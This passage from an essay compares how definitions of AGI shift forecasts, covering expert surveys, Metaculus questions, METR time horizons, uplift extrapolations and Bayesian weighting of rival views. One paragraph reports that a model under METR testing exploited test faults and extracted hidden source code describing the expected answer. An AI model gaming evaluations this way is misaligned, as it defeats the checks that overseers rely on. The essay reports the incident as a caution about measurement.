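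Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only sources that a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still admits strings of symbols that no person would ever produce. He also considers repairing the proof by appealing to people's ability to carry out algorithms, some of which, such as those used in cryptography, produce results that are extremely hard to predict from examples. But people usually need pen and paper for such work, and including their intermediate steps in the data could make it much easier to learn. No one can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, so a machine doesn't need that ability to match a person.

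Language models suggest that at least some human behaviour is learnable, since the next word in a text is something a person did in a particular situation. Chinchilla typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14 percent, while a blind guess from its vocabulary would be right less than once in ten thousand tries. That advantage over guessing is far larger than the theorem requires, although writing is only part of what people do.

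Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like people. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown that human-level AI is inevitable. This is a fair criticism of companies that call it inevitable, but a forecaster can give it a probability without proving that it will happen.

### Human-like and human-level

Searle died in September 2025, and new systems give his defenders no reason to change their minds, since he assumed that the machines would succeed. New systems are a harder test for van Rooij and Guest, who predicted that the machines would fail. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they still call AI systems decoys that cannot reliably approximate human behaviour across all domains. Radboud University, where they work, quotes van Rooij warning researchers not to rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

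This may be good advice for psychologists, who want to know how people think. Researchers have found differences between machines and people, such as the unintended rules behind some of o3's correct answers. But in their 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues also wrote that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. If they treat every apparent success as a sign of poor testing, it is hard to see what result could count against their view.

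Their theorem is also about imitation, but a machine can match people's results without acting as they do. AlphaGo Zero surpassed people at Go without studying human games, and GPT-6 Astra, run in the adapter, finished most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than people take.

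## How definitions move the forecasts made today

Even a forecaster who cares only about results has to say which results count. Surveys give some idea of how much this choice matters, because researchers have asked similar people about differently worded milestones.

### Every task or every occupation

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes two survey questions that should have had almost the same answer. AI Impacts asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.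 It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task by 2047, and the same chance of automating every occupation by 2116. The 69-year gap is odd because occupations seem to consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should already be able to do every occupation.

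The same gap appears in every round of the survey. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* lists the dates for the first three rounds. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates for the fourth, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey round | 50 percent chance of every task | 50 percent chance of every occupation | Gap |
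|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. In the latest round, asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date 56 years later. The latest answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. It thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places it drew names from.

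Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured mental work when they read "task" and physical work when they read "occupation". If so, the wording determined which abilities they counted, as in the invented example of four abilities whose dates ran from 2025 to 2043.

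Some of the variation in forecasts comes from how the question is asked, not from definitions. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For machines doing every task, the 50 percent point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined answers to the questions about tasks and occupations from the 2023 round and got a median of 2073, with a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. He found that people had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the later date for occupations. He also found that when asked about occupations in 2080 or 2100, many respondents in effect put the chance of full automation near zero and many others put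 it near certainty, so a date in the middle represents few of them.

AI researchers are not expert forecasters, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. In 2023, AI researchers expected machines to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Within three years, AI models had solved several of the Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom chose because each solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

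### From "weakly general" to the best professionals

Metaculus avoids some of this ambiguity by listing tests. One question, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve 90 percent of a set of Winograd schemas, do as well as a good student on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to explore a level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Another, about the first "general" AI, requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and sound, high marks in exams on dozens of subjects, the ability to solve programming problems, and the manual skill to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. In July 2026 the site listed forecasts of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI.

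Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that used a much stricter definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the machine must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a machine existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, or 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction.

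The 2050 date applies only to the 80 percent of cases in which the machine arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. News reports can easily turn this forecast into "experts expect AGI in 2050". The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the chance within those cases is 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the experts' 50 percent for 2050 and 75 percent for 2065, so the date would be around 2057.

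Forecasts are much earlier under a looser definition of AGI. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 percent said AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five years. The sample is small, and 52.4 percent of respondents also thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

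| Forecasters | What machines must do | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | pass the "weakly general" tests | August 2028 |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | match a well-trained person across a wide range of mental tasks | 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | pass the "general" tests | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
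| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | beat the best professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Definitions cannot explain all of these differences, because different people made the forecasts at different times. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, yet its date is later than the one AI Impacts gives for every task.

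Under the loosest definitions, AGI is arriving now. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day say AGI was created at about this time, possibly with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Henry Papadatos, director of the French organisation SaferAI, says in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* that the term made sense when AI systems could play only chess or Go, but means less now that they are fairly general.

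### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Kurzweil started from calculations per second, but many forecasters now start from METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In recent years it has doubled about every four months.

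The horizon has a great advantage over a hardware curve because it measures what machines can do. But it treats intelligence as the ability to complete a clearly stated job and assumes that jobs that take people longer are harder for machines. It also does not specify how often the machine has to succeed.

That last choice can move a date by years. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. A curve of the type METR uses passes through both points if:

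chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/289)^0.585)

Here t is the length of the task in minutes. At 27 minutes, t/289 is about 0.093. Raising that to the power 0.585 gives 0.25, so the chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80 percent. For 99 percent success, the same curve gives tasks of about seven seconds. That is far outside the range METR can measure well, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

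At four months per doubling, the 80 percent horizon would reach the present level of the 50 percent horizon in about 14 months. The 99 percent horizon would take almost four years to reach that level, if the curve keeps its shape. A forecaster who wants a machine that can work unsupervised should therefore expect it years later than a forecaster who accepts an even chance of success.

METR updated its measure in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report from The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. If a working year is fifty such weeks, models would reach year-long tasks after 5.6 doublings, in about July 2028. Requiring three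 years' work instead of one adds less than six months. As with Kurzweil's reply to Rothstein, a large change in the requirement changes the forecast date little if the doublings continue.

Many experts evidently doubt that horizons will keep doubling every four months. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey in April, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, but the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. So far the experts look too cautious. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and in May METR already reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

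### What the horizon leaves out

Critics can now cite evidence from METR itself. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers can train models heavily on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Such training is much harder for work like choosing a new research direction, where success is vague or slow to confirm. This is close to Larson's distinction between solving a problem and noticing one.

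Cheating also makes the measurement less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of doing the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and handled such attempts.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws on records of how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real research is much messier than the tests. He also says that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete in that research with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If he is right, a forecast based on the trend is too early under any definition that includes ordinary research work. However, Naam used little or no data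 from Anthropic because the company had not published comparable figures.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project try to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which they define as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon this requires, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate uplift instead, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

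In their simplest model, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. Kokotajlo's lower limit for present uplift, 1.04, would delay it until about spring 2030. Uplift is closer to what the forecast is about than a time horizon is, but people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them, as METR's 2025 experiment with programmers showed.

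Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI, though people still directed the research. In September Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling. Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed a good deal from the published report, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

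Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the superhuman researcher is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and warns that people who argue about timelines are often talking about different milestones.

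Different milestones do not explain the gap between the forecasts of Lifland's team and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Both groups are forecasting when machines will surpass excellent professionals at nearly all mental work, and the team's definition is, if anything, stricter. The experts answered before METR's report appeared, which may account for some of the difference. The rest comes from disagreement about how fast AI can speed up its own development and whether skill at work that can be checked will spread to everything else.

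### Critics who changed their dates

Hofstadter shortened his forecast after language models contradicted his theory of thought. He had long believed that a mind depends on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself. In a 2023 interview, he said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network that passes signals in only one direction, as a language model does when producing each word. In 2008 he had expected machines to take centuries to overtake people. By 2023, part of him thought it would take five years and part of him thought twenty, though he had not based either number on a calculation.

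In 2025 Chollet shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, without changing his definition. He had argued that earlier language models mostly applied memorised patterns, whereas the new reasoning models could adapt to a problem while working on it. He regards this ability as the beginning of real intelligence, and the ARC results let him recognise it.

LeCun has not accepted the forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon. In September 2026 he still said that large language models would not lead to it, because they lack a model of the physical world. If he is right, this flaw will delay human-level AI only for as long as companies rely on such models. He is trying to build an alternative himself.

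Gary Marcus, who reviewed Kurzweil's theory of the cortex, also disputed in September that Astra is AGI. He has long complained that neural networks fail unpredictably in situations unlike those they were trained on. According to Antena 3, the AI risk expert Malcolm Murray said in January that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the complexity of the real world, and that the world's enormous inertia would delay any complete transformation of society. That is a good reason to expect the effects of AI later, but much weaker evidence about when a laboratory will have AGI.

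### Forecasting with several accounts of intelligence

A forecaster can weight each of these accounts by how likely she thinks it is to be true, rather than choosing one, as long as they are all about the same event.

Take an invented example, in which the event is a machine that can do every non-physical job as well as a typical professional by 2035. On the "trend" view, more training and computing will be enough. On the "missing piece" view, machines also need a discovery nobody has made, perhaps about judgment. On the "barrier" view, something about computers prevents them from ever doing all such work. The forecaster gives the views weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and thinks the chance of the event is 0.8 if the trend view is true, 0.4 if the missing-piece view is true and 0.02 if the barrier view is true. Her overall forecast is:

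0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.52

Suppose that by 2028 a model designs a test of AI that METR's staff find useful. The forecaster had beforehand given this a chance of 0.9 on the trend view, 0.3 on the missing-piece view and 0.1 on the barrier view. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies each view's weight by the corresponding chance, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.56.

| View | Weight before | Chance of the result | Product | Weight after |
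|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Missing piece | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Barrier | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With the new weights, her forecast rises from 0.52 to 0.71. If 2028 ends without such a test, she uses the chances of failure instead (0.1, 0.7 and 0.9). The weights then become 0.11, 0.48 and 0.41, and her forecast falls to 0.29. The outcome therefore matters as much to supporters of the trend view as to its critics.

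For this to work, critics have to say what their view rules out or makes unlikely before the result is known. Suppose the defenders of the barrier view say only that a useful test would prove nothing. The forecaster might then assume that, on their view, success and failure each have a 0.5 chance. After a success, she would give the barrier view a weight of 0.16 instead of 0.04, and her forecast would rise only to 0.62. By not making a prediction, the defenders avoid most of the loss from a success, but they also give up most of what they would have gained from a failure.

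Kapor's bet met this requirement, as did the ARC Prize Foundation's published conditions for passing. Searle's argument does not rule out any performance by a machine, so it should not affect the weights. To meet the requirement, Van Rooij and Guest would still have to name the situations in which they expect AI systems to fail.

Likewise, if companies don't slow down and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, anyone who gave the account from Lifland's team a lot of weight should give it less.
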